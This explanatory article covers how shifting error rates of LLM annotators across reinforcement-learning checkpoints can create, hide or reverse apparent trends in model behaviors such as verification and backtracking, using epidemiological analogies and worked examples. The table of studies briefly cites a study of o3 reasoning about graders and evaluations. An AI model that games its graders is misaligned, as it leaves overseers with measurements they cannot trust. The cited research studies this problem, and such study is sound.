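# Annotation error that changes across training checkpoints, and the false trends it produces

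## How behaviors are counted in training traces, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Accuracy usually rises over a training run, and the way the model works also changes. It may begin to check its answers, drop approaches that fail, or write code where it used to calculate in prose. Researchers want to know which of these behaviors become more common, and when. A run produces far more text than people can read, so researchers commonly have a second language model label whether each attempt shows a given behavior. They then plot the share of positive labels against the training step.

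A curve showing how often a behavior occurs across checkpoints depends on both what the trained model did and how well the labeling model recognized it. Training can change the length, language and style of the text, which can make the behavior easier or harder to recognize. The curve can then rise even though the behavior has not become more common, or stay flat when its frequency has changed.

### The usual procedure

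Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. They run every checkpoint on the same tasks and collect the traces. A trace is the full text of one attempt, including the reasoning, any tool calls and their outputs, and the answer. A language model called the annotator (papers also call it a judge, grader, monitor or verifier) then labels the traces. It receives each trace and a prompt that defines the behavior, and it returns a label or a count. The average over one checkpoint's traces gives one point on a graph of the behavior over training.

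Several later studies build on the counting method in Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. The team trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o-mini count the distinct occurrences of four behaviors in each trace, using a separate question with examples for each behavior: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (revising an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting (splitting the problem into steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the target back to the inputs). In the average counts, verification and backtracking emerged in Qwen as its scores climbed, while Llama showed very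 little of either. This pattern suggested an explanation for why some models improve under reinforcement learning while others stall, and the team then tested that explanation with other experiments.

Studies count behaviors in different units. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025), which studies models that search the web, defines a behavior's frequency as the share of traces that show it. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the annotator assigns each step of a trace exactly one type. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), the model already backtracked in every response at the start, so the share of traces with backtracking would have stayed at 100% and revealed no change. The paper instead measures each behavior's share of all the behaviors that gpt-4.1-mini found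 in 480 responses. With this measure, verification's share can fall merely because another behavior became more frequent. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) replaces the annotator with a keyword list, in which words such as "wait" and "double-check" mark the behaviors. Keyword lists make the same kinds of errors as language models.

The simplest unit, one yes-or-no label per trace, is enough to define those errors. The true rate is the share of traces that contain the behavior. The apparent rate, which the graph shows, is the share that the annotator labels as containing it.

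### A correct label, a miss and a false alarm

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and run code in the middle of its reasoning. In one trace they print, the model must count the amounts for which the greedy method, which always takes the largest coin that fits, uses the fewest possible coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. The model writes a test that calls a function named "greedy", but this piece of code doesn't define the function, so the interpreter returns an error. The model writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", adds the missing definition and runs the code again, this time successfully.

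Suppose we are counting self-correction, meaning that the model meets an error in its code and repairs it. This trace contains self-correction, so the correct label is "yes". If a later checkpoint repairs the same error in the same way but without any remark, the correct label is still "yes". An annotator that relies on words like "Oops" may answer "no", which is a miss. A false alarm can happen when the code runs properly the first time, and the model then writes "let me correct that" but only tidies the printout. If the annotator answers "yes", it is wrong because the code had no error to repair.

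Identifying a wrong label requires a reference label, which is treated as true. A person or a mechanical check can supply it. For self-correction, the interpreter's record provides much of the evidence, because it shows whether an error occurred and whether the changed code then ran. Researchers can also create cases with known answers. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserts known faults into tool-use traces, so any flag on a clean trace is a false alarm by construction. Verification in plain prose leaves no such record, so a careful reader usually has to supply the reference label.

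The reference label also depends on how the behavior is defined. The prompt in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines backtracking as explicitly revising approaches upon identifying errors or dead ends, which fits the coin trace well enough. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* requires the model to abandon a failed line of reasoning for an alternative, and adding a missing function hardly amounts to that. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the trace contains backtracking without either having misread it.

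### The error rates

The table below uses invented numbers. An annotator has labeled 1,000 traces from one checkpoint for self-correction, and reference labels exist for all of them.

| | Annotator: yes | Annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Self-correction absent | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The apparent rate is 24%, because the 80 false alarms outnumber the 40 misses.

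Recall is the share of real cases that the annotator labels positive, here 160 of 200, or 80%. It is also called the true-positive rate or, in medicine, sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of traces without the behavior that the annotator labels positive, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 90% here. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 160 of 240, or about 67%.

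Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A perfect annotator scores 1, and one that answers "yes" equally often whether or not the behavior is present scores 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing annotators by J, or by a simple rescaling of it, when comparing models, because an annotator with fixed error rates multiplies every true difference by J.

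Precision is a poor guide for such comparisons because it changes with the true rate. If recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, but only 50 traces in 1,000 contain the behavior, the annotator finds 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to about 30%, even though the annotator's error rates are the same as before. Collot and colleagues report a real case from safety testing, in which an annotator with 76% recall and 85% specificity had a precision of only 32% because violations made up just 8.3% of the sample. A fall in precision between two checkpoints therefore does not show that the annotator has got worse. If precision stays steady while the true rate changes, that suggests the error rates have changed.

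The wording of the prompt can change both error rates at once. The prompt in *SimpleRL-Zoo* includes the instruction to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviors, and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) still used close variants of it. Such an instruction plausibly raises both recall and the false alarm rate, in which case J rises only if recall increases more.

### When the errors differ between groups

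Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare groups, such as patients with a disease and healthy controls, using questionnaires and tests that are sometimes wrong. Misclassification is non-differential when the error rates are the same in the groups compared, and differential when they are not. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains that non-differential errors in a yes-or-no variable bias the estimated difference toward zero, whereas differential errors can bias it in either direction.

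Recall bias is a familiar example. Someone with a disease may search their memory for possible causes harder than a healthy person does, and so report more of them. Vestergaard, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women*, measured this by comparing women's reports with payroll records from Danish hospitals. Among women who had worked nights according to the records, 86.2% of those with breast cancer reported it, compared with 80.6% of matched controls. (These percentages are also recall in the statistical sense.) Only 58 of the patients had worked nights, and the interval for the gap runs from −4.8 to 16.0 percentage points, so chance could account for it. Taken at face value, though, the measured error rates would reduce an apparent 12% increase in the odds of breast cancer to 5% in the team's hypothetical study of night work.

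High overall accuracy does little to prevent biased estimates. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) presents a simulated drug study in which the true effect on adverse events is 1.0. An annotator with random errors gives an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators are more accurate overall, but each makes its errors in a single group. The one that undercounts events among treated patients gives 0.37, and the one that undercounts them among controls gives 1.43.

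Crayton (2026) applies the idea to language models in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. The study used an automatic scorer to measure how often models made unsupported claims when asked about things that do not exist, under six different prompts. On 288 answers, the scorer reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.916, which most people would accept. Its false alarms ranged from 1 in 38 negative answers under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another, but these counts are too small to establish that the rates differ. A larger comparison on matched cases gives firmer evidence of a problem, since the scorer's labels showed a difference of 9.3 percentage points between two prompts while the reference labels showed 2.3. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may also contain errors.

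### Spectrum bias

Differential error can come from the mix of cases being tested as well as from patients' memories. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace this idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test mostly errs near the cut-off, so its recall and specificity depend on how many borderline cases a group contains. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either plainly pregnant or very likely not, than in a wider population that includes very early pregnancies. This is usually called spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because accuracy can vary between groups even when the study is sound.

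These differences can change what a result means. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers try it on hospital patients with clear infections and on controls from an orthopedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. For a patient with a 10% prior chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the hospital figures and 50% by the general-population figures. Sensitivity also varies between groups in real tests. *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test* reports that, in Kenyan hospitals, one dipstick detected 66.0% of urinary infections in women and 44.3% in men.

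### Why a checkpoint resembles a patient group

An annotator that looks for a behavior in training traces is like a diagnostic test for a disease, and the traces from each checkpoint are like a different group of patients. Each group has its own mix of obvious cases, borderline cases and lookalikes. Training changes that mix, so the same annotator with the same prompt can have different recall at steps 50 and 250.

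Gandhi and colleagues describe a change that could have this effect. Earlier in training, Qwen checked its arithmetic in words, writing, for example, "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Their annotator's prompt gave written checks as examples. If silent checking counts as verification, an annotator with that prompt may well miss more of it late in the run, and the curve would understate how much the model checked. If verification requires words, the fall is real. Researchers need to decide which definition they are using before they can measure the annotator's recall.

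Traces that lack the behavior also change during training. A model may get into the habit of writing "let me double-check" without then checking anything, which would raise the false-positive rate. Greater length alone could also raise it if one positive step is enough to label the whole trace positive. Suppose each step in a trace without the behavior has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly labeled positive. The false-positive rate is then about 10% for a 10-step trace and about 39% for a 50-step trace.

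How much error rates change during training is an empirical question, so assuming that they stay constant requires evidence. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their case for J assumes stable error rates across the models compared, and two checkpoints of one run count as two models for this purpose.

Two related problems are easier to deal with. An annotator with the same error rates at every checkpoint misstates how often a behavior occurs and makes changes in it look smaller, but it does not turn a flat true rate into a slope. An annotator whose version changes partway, perhaps because its provider updates the model, can distort the measured trend, and researchers can prevent this by labeling all the traces with one fixed version. Even then, the error rates can change between checkpoints because, as Crayton points out, a scorer's measured performance on one population of texts may not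 carry over to another.

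## How changing error rates create or hide a trend

An annotator's positive labels come from two groups of traces. Some traces contain the behavior and the annotator recognized it. Others lack it and the annotator raised a false alarm. Write π for the true rate, s for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Traces with the behavior contribute πs to the apparent rate p, and traces without it contribute (1 − π)f, so

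p = πs + (1 − π)f.

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies this formula to diagnostic codes in medical records. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a condition, and the codes identify 70% of the patients who have it but wrongly mark 10% of those who don't. On average, the codes mark 7 patients correctly and 9 wrongly, so the apparent rate is 16% instead of 10%.

Collecting the terms in π gives p = f + Jπ, where J = s − f is Youden's J. The apparent rate is therefore a linear function of the true rate, with intercept f and slope J. The two rates are equal at only one point, where misses and false alarms balance. For an annotator with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, that point is a true rate of 16.7%. The annotator overstates the rate of behaviors rarer than that and understates the rate of more common ones. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*,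 encountered this problem while looking for ways to track quantities such as the monthly number of news articles about terrorism. His text classifier had an F1 score of nearly 90%, yet its counts were consistently too high or too low when the share of positives differed from that in its training data.

### Constant error shrinks a trend

If s and f are the same at two checkpoints, subtracting one apparent rate from the other removes f and leaves

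Δp = JΔπ,

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, a true rise from 10% to 30% appears as a rise from 10.8% to 28.4%, or 17.6 points instead of 20. A much worse annotator, with s = 0.60 and f = 0.40, has a J of 0.20 and would show the same rise as 42% to 46%. That is easy to lose in sampling noise, but the direction is right, as it always is when the error rates are constant and J is above zero. (At J = 0 the curve is flat whatever happens, and a negative J turns it upside down.)

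Researchers rely on this reasoning when they trust a judge to measure changes but not levels. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that its judge tends to rate responses as less harmful than people do. It argues that subtracting one group's score from another's cancels a constant offset, and so uses the judge to track relative changes over training. The argument is right if the offset is constant, but the offset differed between the study's environments. It was largest in one that involved advice on actions and absent in one with political questions, so it evidently depends on the text. Agreement figures for each environment don't show whether the offset also changed between the start and end of training.

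Ratios rest on a similar assumption, that recall is the same in both groups being compared. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses a judge that misses many state-aligned answers but has a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. With f close to zero, p is roughly πs, so if both groups have the same s, it cancels when one group's rate is divided by the other's. If a behavior triples from 10% to 30% while recall drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the apparent rate only doubles, from 9% to 18%, even with no false positives.

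### Splitting a change into three parts

When the error rates do move, the change in the apparent rate is Δp = Δf + Δ(Jπ). The change in a product equals the mean of the first quantity times the change in the second, plus the mean of the second times the change in the first. Using this for J and π, and writing ΔJ as Δs − Δf, gives

Δp = (mean J)Δπ + (mean π)Δs + (1 − mean π)Δf,

where each mean is the average of the values at the two checkpoints. This is exact, however large the changes are.

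The Δπ term is the real change in behavior, scaled down by the annotator's average J. The Δs term is the effect of recognizing a larger or smaller share of the real cases. It is weighted by the mean true rate because an annotator can miss a behavior only where it occurs. The Δf term is the effect of raising more or fewer false alarms, weighted by the share of traces that lack the behavior.

These weights make false positives the main danger for rare behaviors. At a true rate of 10%, raising the false-positive rate by one point adds 0.9 points to the curve, while raising recall by one point adds 0.1. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. When 0.1% of items break a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged items do not break it, and the measured rate is 90% too high at a recall of 0.90.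 When a behavior is present in most traces, a change in recall moves the curve more than an equal change in the false-positive rate.

### A false rise and a hidden one

The table works through two invented cases. The contributions are in percentage points and add up to the change in the apparent rate.

| | False rise | Hidden rise |
|---|---|---|
| True rate π | 10% → 10% | 20% → 30% |
| Recall s | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
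| False-positive rate f | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| Apparent rate p | 10.8% → 18.0% | 19.6% → 19.4% |
| Contribution of the true rate | 0 | +7.3 |
| Contribution of recall | 0 | −7.5 |
| Contribution of false alarms | +7.2 | 0 |
| Precision | 83% → 50% | 92% → 93% |

In the false rise, 100 of every 1,000 traces contain the behavior at both checkpoints, and the annotator finds 90 of them each time. Among the other 900, false alarms rise from 18 to 90. The total flagged therefore rises from 108 to 180, which makes the behavior appear two-thirds more common. Better recall could not have produced this rise, because increasing recall from 0.90 to 1 would add only one percentage point to the measured rate.

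In the hidden rise, the number of traces with the behavior goes from 200 to 300 per 1,000. The annotator finds 180 of them at both checkpoints, since 90% of 200 equals 60% of 300. False alarms fall slightly, from 16 to 14, because fewer traces lack the behavior. The apparent rate therefore stays almost flat, going from 19.6% to 19.4%, even though the model uses the behavior 50% more often. If recall had dropped to 0.50, the apparent rate would have fallen to 16.4%, reversing the trend.

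The exact size of each contribution depends on a convention. Averaging the two checkpoints splits the joint effect of two simultaneous changes evenly between them. Using the starting values instead would break the hidden rise down into +8.8 points from the true rate, −6.0 from recall and −3.0 from the two changing together. The total is −0.2 points either way.

Shifts larger than a 30-point fall in recall or a fivefold increase in false alarms occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers that grade answers during reinforcement learning, cites a verifier without access to reference answers whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If half the answers had been correct throughout, this shift alone would have added about 25 points to the apparent success rate.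 The measurements come from fixed sets of outputs, so they show how far the false-positive rate can move between models, not how far it moves in a typical run.

### Reversals in real data

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a reversed trend in an actual training run. They measured how often the open model OLMo-3 revised its reasoning before and after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. A panel with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from the two checkpoints, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. After the sentences were weighted to represent each checkpoint's output, the panel's labels showed that revisions rose from 1.3% before training to 15.9% after. According to the team's main judge, they fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

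If we treat the panel's labels as true, the formula gives limits on the judge's false-positive rate, f, at each checkpoint. At the base checkpoint almost no sentences were revisions, so nearly all of the judge's 26% were false alarms, and f was between 25% and 26% whatever the recall. At the final checkpoint f was at most about 15%, because a higher value would have pushed the apparent rate above 12.9% even with no correct detections. The false-positive rate therefore fell by roughly 10 points or more, enough to hide a real increase of nearly 15 points. These figures are rough, since sixty sentences is a small sample and Kou and colleagues treat the audit as descriptive. A second judge gave rates of 1.5% and 12.9%, close to the panel's. The two judges agreed with the panel on individual sentences to a similar degree (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 for the judge with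 the reversed trend and 0.71 for the other), so an ordinary agreement check would have given little sign that one judge's trend was reversed.

False alarms had the larger effect in that case because revisions were rare. Recall mattered more in a comparison from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where most answers were correct. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, then read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, but by the judge's raw labels Gemma was 12.7 points worse (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3).

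Fiedler also reports the judge's error rates for each model, so we can put them into the decomposition, with Gemma in place of the later checkpoint. The judge marked 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers as correct, and 98.8% of Qwen's. Its false-positive rate was 65.2% for Gemma and 60.5% for Qwen.

- Real difference in accuracy: 0.24 × 4.8 = +1.1 points
- Difference in recall: 0.742 × (−24.2) = −18.0 points
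- Difference in false alarms: 0.258 × 4.7 = +1.2 points

These sum to −15.6 points rather than −12.7 because Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate set of questions, but they leave little doubt about the cause. The judge's J was so low that the real difference had little effect on the measured difference, and the judge's lower recall for Gemma outweighed it. This example compares two models rather than two checkpoints, but the arithmetic is the same.

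Unequal errors can also produce nearly the right gap between two models by luck. On law questions, the same judge estimated the two models' accuracies at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates are more than double the true values, but the estimated gap of 2.5 points is close to the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler calls this a coincidence.

### What a change in precision can and cannot show

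Researchers often check an annotator by reading a sample of its positive labels, which measures precision. Precision equals πs/p, so it changes with the true rate. If s stays at 0.90 and f at 0.02, precision is 83% when 10% of traces contain the behavior and 95% when 30% do.

Error rates can also change while precision stays steady. In the hidden rise above, recall falls by a third while precision goes from 92% to 93%. Checking only the traces labeled positive does not reveal the drop in recall, because the 120 traces that the annotator misses at the later checkpoint are all labeled negative.

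The check does help with the false rise if one multiplies precision by the apparent rate, p. The product is πs, the share of all traces that the annotator correctly labels positive. In the false rise, πs is 9% at both checkpoints (83% of 10.8%, and 50% of 18.0%), so the extra positive labels are all false alarms. But πs is also constant in the hidden rise, at 18%, so a constant πs implies a constant true rate only if recall is constant too.

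### How longer traces change the error rate

When one flagged step is enough to label a whole trace positive, longer traces are more likely to be labeled positive by mistake. If the annotator wrongly flags an ordinary step 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, the false-positive rate for a trace of n ordinary steps is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 9.5% for 20 steps and 39% for 100.

Recall per trace also rises with length, because an annotator that misses the behavior has more chances to flag some other step by mistake, which still gives the trace the right label. Suppose the behavior occurs in one step of a trace and the annotator recognizes that step 70% of the time. Recall per trace is then about 73% at 20 steps and 82% at 100. If 10% of traces contain the behavior at both checkpoints, and training lengthens every trace from 20 steps to 100, the apparent rate climbs from about 16% to 44%, even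 though the behavior is no more common and the annotator is no worse at judging each step.

If the annotator's mistakes cluster instead of occurring independently, for instance because one trace repeats a misleading phrase many times, fewer traces contain at least one mistake and the effect is smaller. Plotting the share of steps instead of the share of traces avoids the compounding, but it measures something different. If a model checks its work once per trace and its traces get longer, the rate per step will fall.

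Problem difficulty can have a similar effect on recall. The verifier in *Checking the Checkers* rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Across just these two groups, overall recall is about 95% when the hard problems supply a tenth of the correct answers. If training improves the model until they supply half, recall drops to about 75%, even though the verifier's rejection rates within each group haven't changed.

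### A simulation in which the estimate had the wrong sign

Researchers may also use annotator labels in a regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several predictors at once. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan tested how classification errors affect these estimates in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). They generated data from known relationships, added labels from a simulated classifier, and compared the estimates with the true values. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 10,000 observations, of which 100 to 400 also had human labels.

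The four simulations varied whether the classifier measured a predictor or the outcome, and whether its errors were random or systematic, meaning related to another variable in the regression. When the classifier measured a predictor with random errors, at 72% accuracy, the naive estimate, which treats the labels as correct, was much too close to zero. In the systematic version, the classifier made fewer false alarms and more misses at higher values of the outcome. Although its accuracy was slightly higher, at 74%, the naive estimate had the wrong sign.

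A plot of behavior against training step is more like the simulations in which the classifier measured the outcome, because the training step acts as a predictor. In those simulations, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors and a predictor was enough to cause severe bias. When the team varied how strongly the errors depended on a predictor, the bias in the naive estimate switched from negative to positive.

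They tested four corrections, all of which use information from the human labels:

- GMM calibration predicts the true values of a misclassified predictor from the classifier's labels and the other variables, then combines the result with an estimate from the human labels alone.
- Multiple imputation treats the missing human labels as missing data and fills them in many times over.
- Pseudo-likelihood plugs summary error rates into the statistical model.
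- Maximum likelihood adjustment, the team's own method, estimates the classifier's errors together with the relationship of interest, and lets the errors depend on the other variables.

| Classifier measures | Errors | GMM calibration | Multiple imputation | Pseudo-likelihood | Maximum likelihood adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Random | Worked | Worked | Biased | Worked |
| Predictor | Systematic | Biased | Worked | Biased | Worked |
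| Outcome | Random | — | Biased | Biased | Worked |
| Outcome | Systematic | — | Biased | Biased | Worked |

The dashes appear because GMM calibration does not apply to a misclassified outcome. Pseudo-likelihood's failure under systematic error is the most relevant to training curves, since applying one overall recall and one overall false-positive rate to every checkpoint leaves out the same kind of variation. With maximum likelihood adjustment, some estimates became biased again when the team left out a variable on which the errors depended. A correction for training traces might fail in this way if it allowed for the training step but not for, say, trace length. Using only the human labels was less precise but gave unbiased results in all four simulations.

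The team found the problem in real data too. They took 448,000 news-site comments that people had labeled for toxicity and ran them through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, which was 92% accurate. A regression on Perspective's labels showed a small negative direct relationship between a comment's likes and its toxicity, but a regression on the human labels detected none.

### Why the graph alone cannot settle it

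Two checkpoints provide two apparent rates, but the formula contains six unknowns (π, s and f at each checkpoint), so many combinations fit equally well. Suppose the apparent rate rises from 10.8% to 18.0%, and we know that the first checkpoint had a true rate of 10%, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02. The behavior may have stayed at 10% while the false-positive rate rose to 10%, increased to 18.2% with no change in the annotator, or halved to 5% while the false-positive rate rose to 14.2%. Labeling more traces reduces the sampling error around 10.8% and 18.0% but doesn't show which explanation is correct. Adding a second annotator isn't enough either. In the OLMo-3 audit, the two judges disagreed about the direction of the trend, and the panel's labels were needed to show which one was right.

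*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from customer-facing agents that handle transactions, in which the judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper points out that a rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate without independent human labels, since a judge that detects nothing returns 0% whatever the agents do. It also concludes that any nonzero rate from a judge with low recall is an undercount, but false positives can make it an overcount. With a recall of about 20%, an apparent rate of 10% implies a true rate of around 50% if there are no false positives, and zero if the false-positive rate is 10%.

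Methods for measuring trends with classifiers have had to assume that something stays fixed. Forman's method allows the share of positives to change but explicitly excludes cases where the positives or negatives themselves change in character, as they may well do during reinforcement learning. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimates the prevalence of toxic comments over time on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. It also requires choosing what to assume is stable, and finds that a wrong choice affects the estimates less when the classifier is more accurate.

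Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out changing error rates as the explanation for a trend. *Counting drugs to understand the disease* tests whether better detection could explain a recorded rise in new diabetes cases between 1994 and 2003. Among women the rise was about 4.8% a year. To produce that with no real increase, the share of cases detected would have had to grow by roughly half in nine years, and the study finds that the trend remains even after allowing for unrealistically large changes in detection. A similar defense of a training curve needs either a credible limit on how far s and f could have moved or reference labels from the checkpoints themselves. With those labels, one can estimate s and f and solve the formula for π, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for a single model.

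## What published behavior curves measured and how they were checked

A graph of an annotator's labels is not enough to establish the true trend, so it matters what else the researchers measured. Gandhi and colleagues and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, both from March 2025, set the pattern that later studies followed. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* applied it later that year to a model being trained to reason more briefly. More recently, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, compared two ways of training a model, and *Apriel-Reasoner* compared a model before and after training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked how often OpenAI's model o3 reasoned about graders and evaluations.

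| Study | Models | Tasks labeled | Annotator | Unit | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | GPT-4o-mini | Occurrences per trace | None reported |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Ten base models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | OlympiadBench | GPT-4o | Share of traces | Keyword comparison, manual review of positive labels |
| *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | gpt-4.1-mini | Share of all labeled behaviors | Keyword counts alongside |
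| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3 models | AIME 2025 | GPT-4o | Share of traces | None reported |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | One model, 15 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | GPT-5.4 | Share of steps | None reported |
| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | o3 | Alignment and capability evaluations | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Share of traces | Control condition, length comparison, manual review of terms |

(OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems.)

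None of the six studies reports its annotator's recall or false-positive rate at separate checkpoints. The audit of OLMo-3 by Kou and colleagues, in which people labeled sentences from both ends of a run, is still unusual. A curve without such a check is unverified but not necessarily wrong. If the annotator's error rates held steady, a plotted rise in the share of traces showing a behavior is real and probably understated. Several of the studies also contain other evidence for or against a false trend.

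### Counting occurrences on Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, which makes its answers repeatable but no more accurate. They chose the four behaviors partly because they are easy to identify in text. They describe their pipeline as reliable but report no comparison with human labels.

Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to improve. The added length alone could have inflated the behavior counts. If an annotator wrongly reports one verification for every 40 lines of text, a trace that grows from 40 lines to 120 gains two false verifications. Qwen later began checking its work silently, and if the annotator missed this, the counts would have been too low. We can't tell from the published counts how large either error was.

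The paper's main conclusion does not depend on the curve. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions under instructions to use some behaviors and avoid others, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen when the solutions included backtracking. It did equally well when the solutions showed the right behaviors but reached wrong answers. When the team removed the reasoning or replaced it with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30–35% accuracy. A program can check a Countdown answer, so an annotator's errors cannot have produced these differences.

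Other findings in the paper do rely on the annotator. One is that reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification in the prepared Llama while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined. Another is that, before any training, Qwen-2.5-3B showed more of all four behaviors than either Llama-3.2-3B or the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. These findings may well be correct, but they depend on the annotator applying the same standard to the texts being compared.

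### One label per trace across ten models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models, each on roughly 8,000 math problems, and rewarded only correct answers. It kept three of the four behaviors from the Countdown study, but treated backward chaining as irrelevant to its task and replaced it with enumeration, which means considering every case. GPT-4o identified the behaviors in each response.

The curves differed widely between models. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, the share of responses with subgoal setting grew four- to fivefold. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, enumeration and verification grew three- to fourfold. Verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost 0% to about 50%. Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviors often from the start and changed little.

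This variety is mildly reassuring, because an annotator that labeled more freely at later checkpoints should have produced a rise for every model. The results for Mistral-7B-v0.1 are also reassuring. Many of its responses ran to the length limit in incoherent text that mixed languages, yet GPT-4o's rates for it stayed low. Length alone evidently did not raise the rates there, although incoherent text contains less that could be mistaken for the labeled behaviors than a long, orderly solution does.

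The flat curves for the larger Qwen models could miss an increase in reflection, because a yes-or-no label does not register a second or third check in a trace that already contains one. The paper concludes from these curves that longer responses do not always bring more reflection, but if most traces already contained a check early in training, the models could have checked their work far more often by the end without moving the curves. A count of occurrences, as in the Countdown study, would have shown such an increase.

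### What the manual review covered

*SimpleRL-Zoo* examined its labels directly in one case, DeepSeek-Math-7B. It compared GPT-4o's labels with a list of seven keywords and phrases, including "recheck", "wait" and "try again". The keywords remained rare throughout training, while GPT-4o found more and more reasoning behaviors. To explain the difference, *SimpleRL-Zoo* looked at behaviors that GPT-4o had recorded and found that many contained none of the keywords.

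The review gives a plausible reason for the flat keyword curve. It is a much weaker test of GPT-4o, because it covered only positive labels and couldn't reveal behavior that GPT-4o missed. The paper also doesn't report what proportion of the labels were right, or whether that proportion changed during training.

Two of the paper's printed examples also raise doubts. The paper presents the first as backtracking and verification without keywords, but the trace contains "Let's try again", which is on the keyword list. In the second, the trained model finds the angle between two lines. The paper describes this as implicit verification, in which the model recalculates the dot product and the lengths of two vectors, but the trace shows the model calculating each only once, as an ordinary step toward the answer. Under the prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner*, such a step would count as forward reasoning.

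The base model responded to the same problem by asking what the question meant, without attempting a solution. An annotator would find nothing in that response to mistake for verification, but could mistake the many intermediate results in a full solution for it. DeepSeek-Math's responses grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 training iterations (a token is a word or part of a word). If GPT-4o often counted ordinary calculation as checking, its false-positive rate would have risen as the model learned to write out solutions, which would have affected the measured trend. We can't estimate how often that happened from one example.

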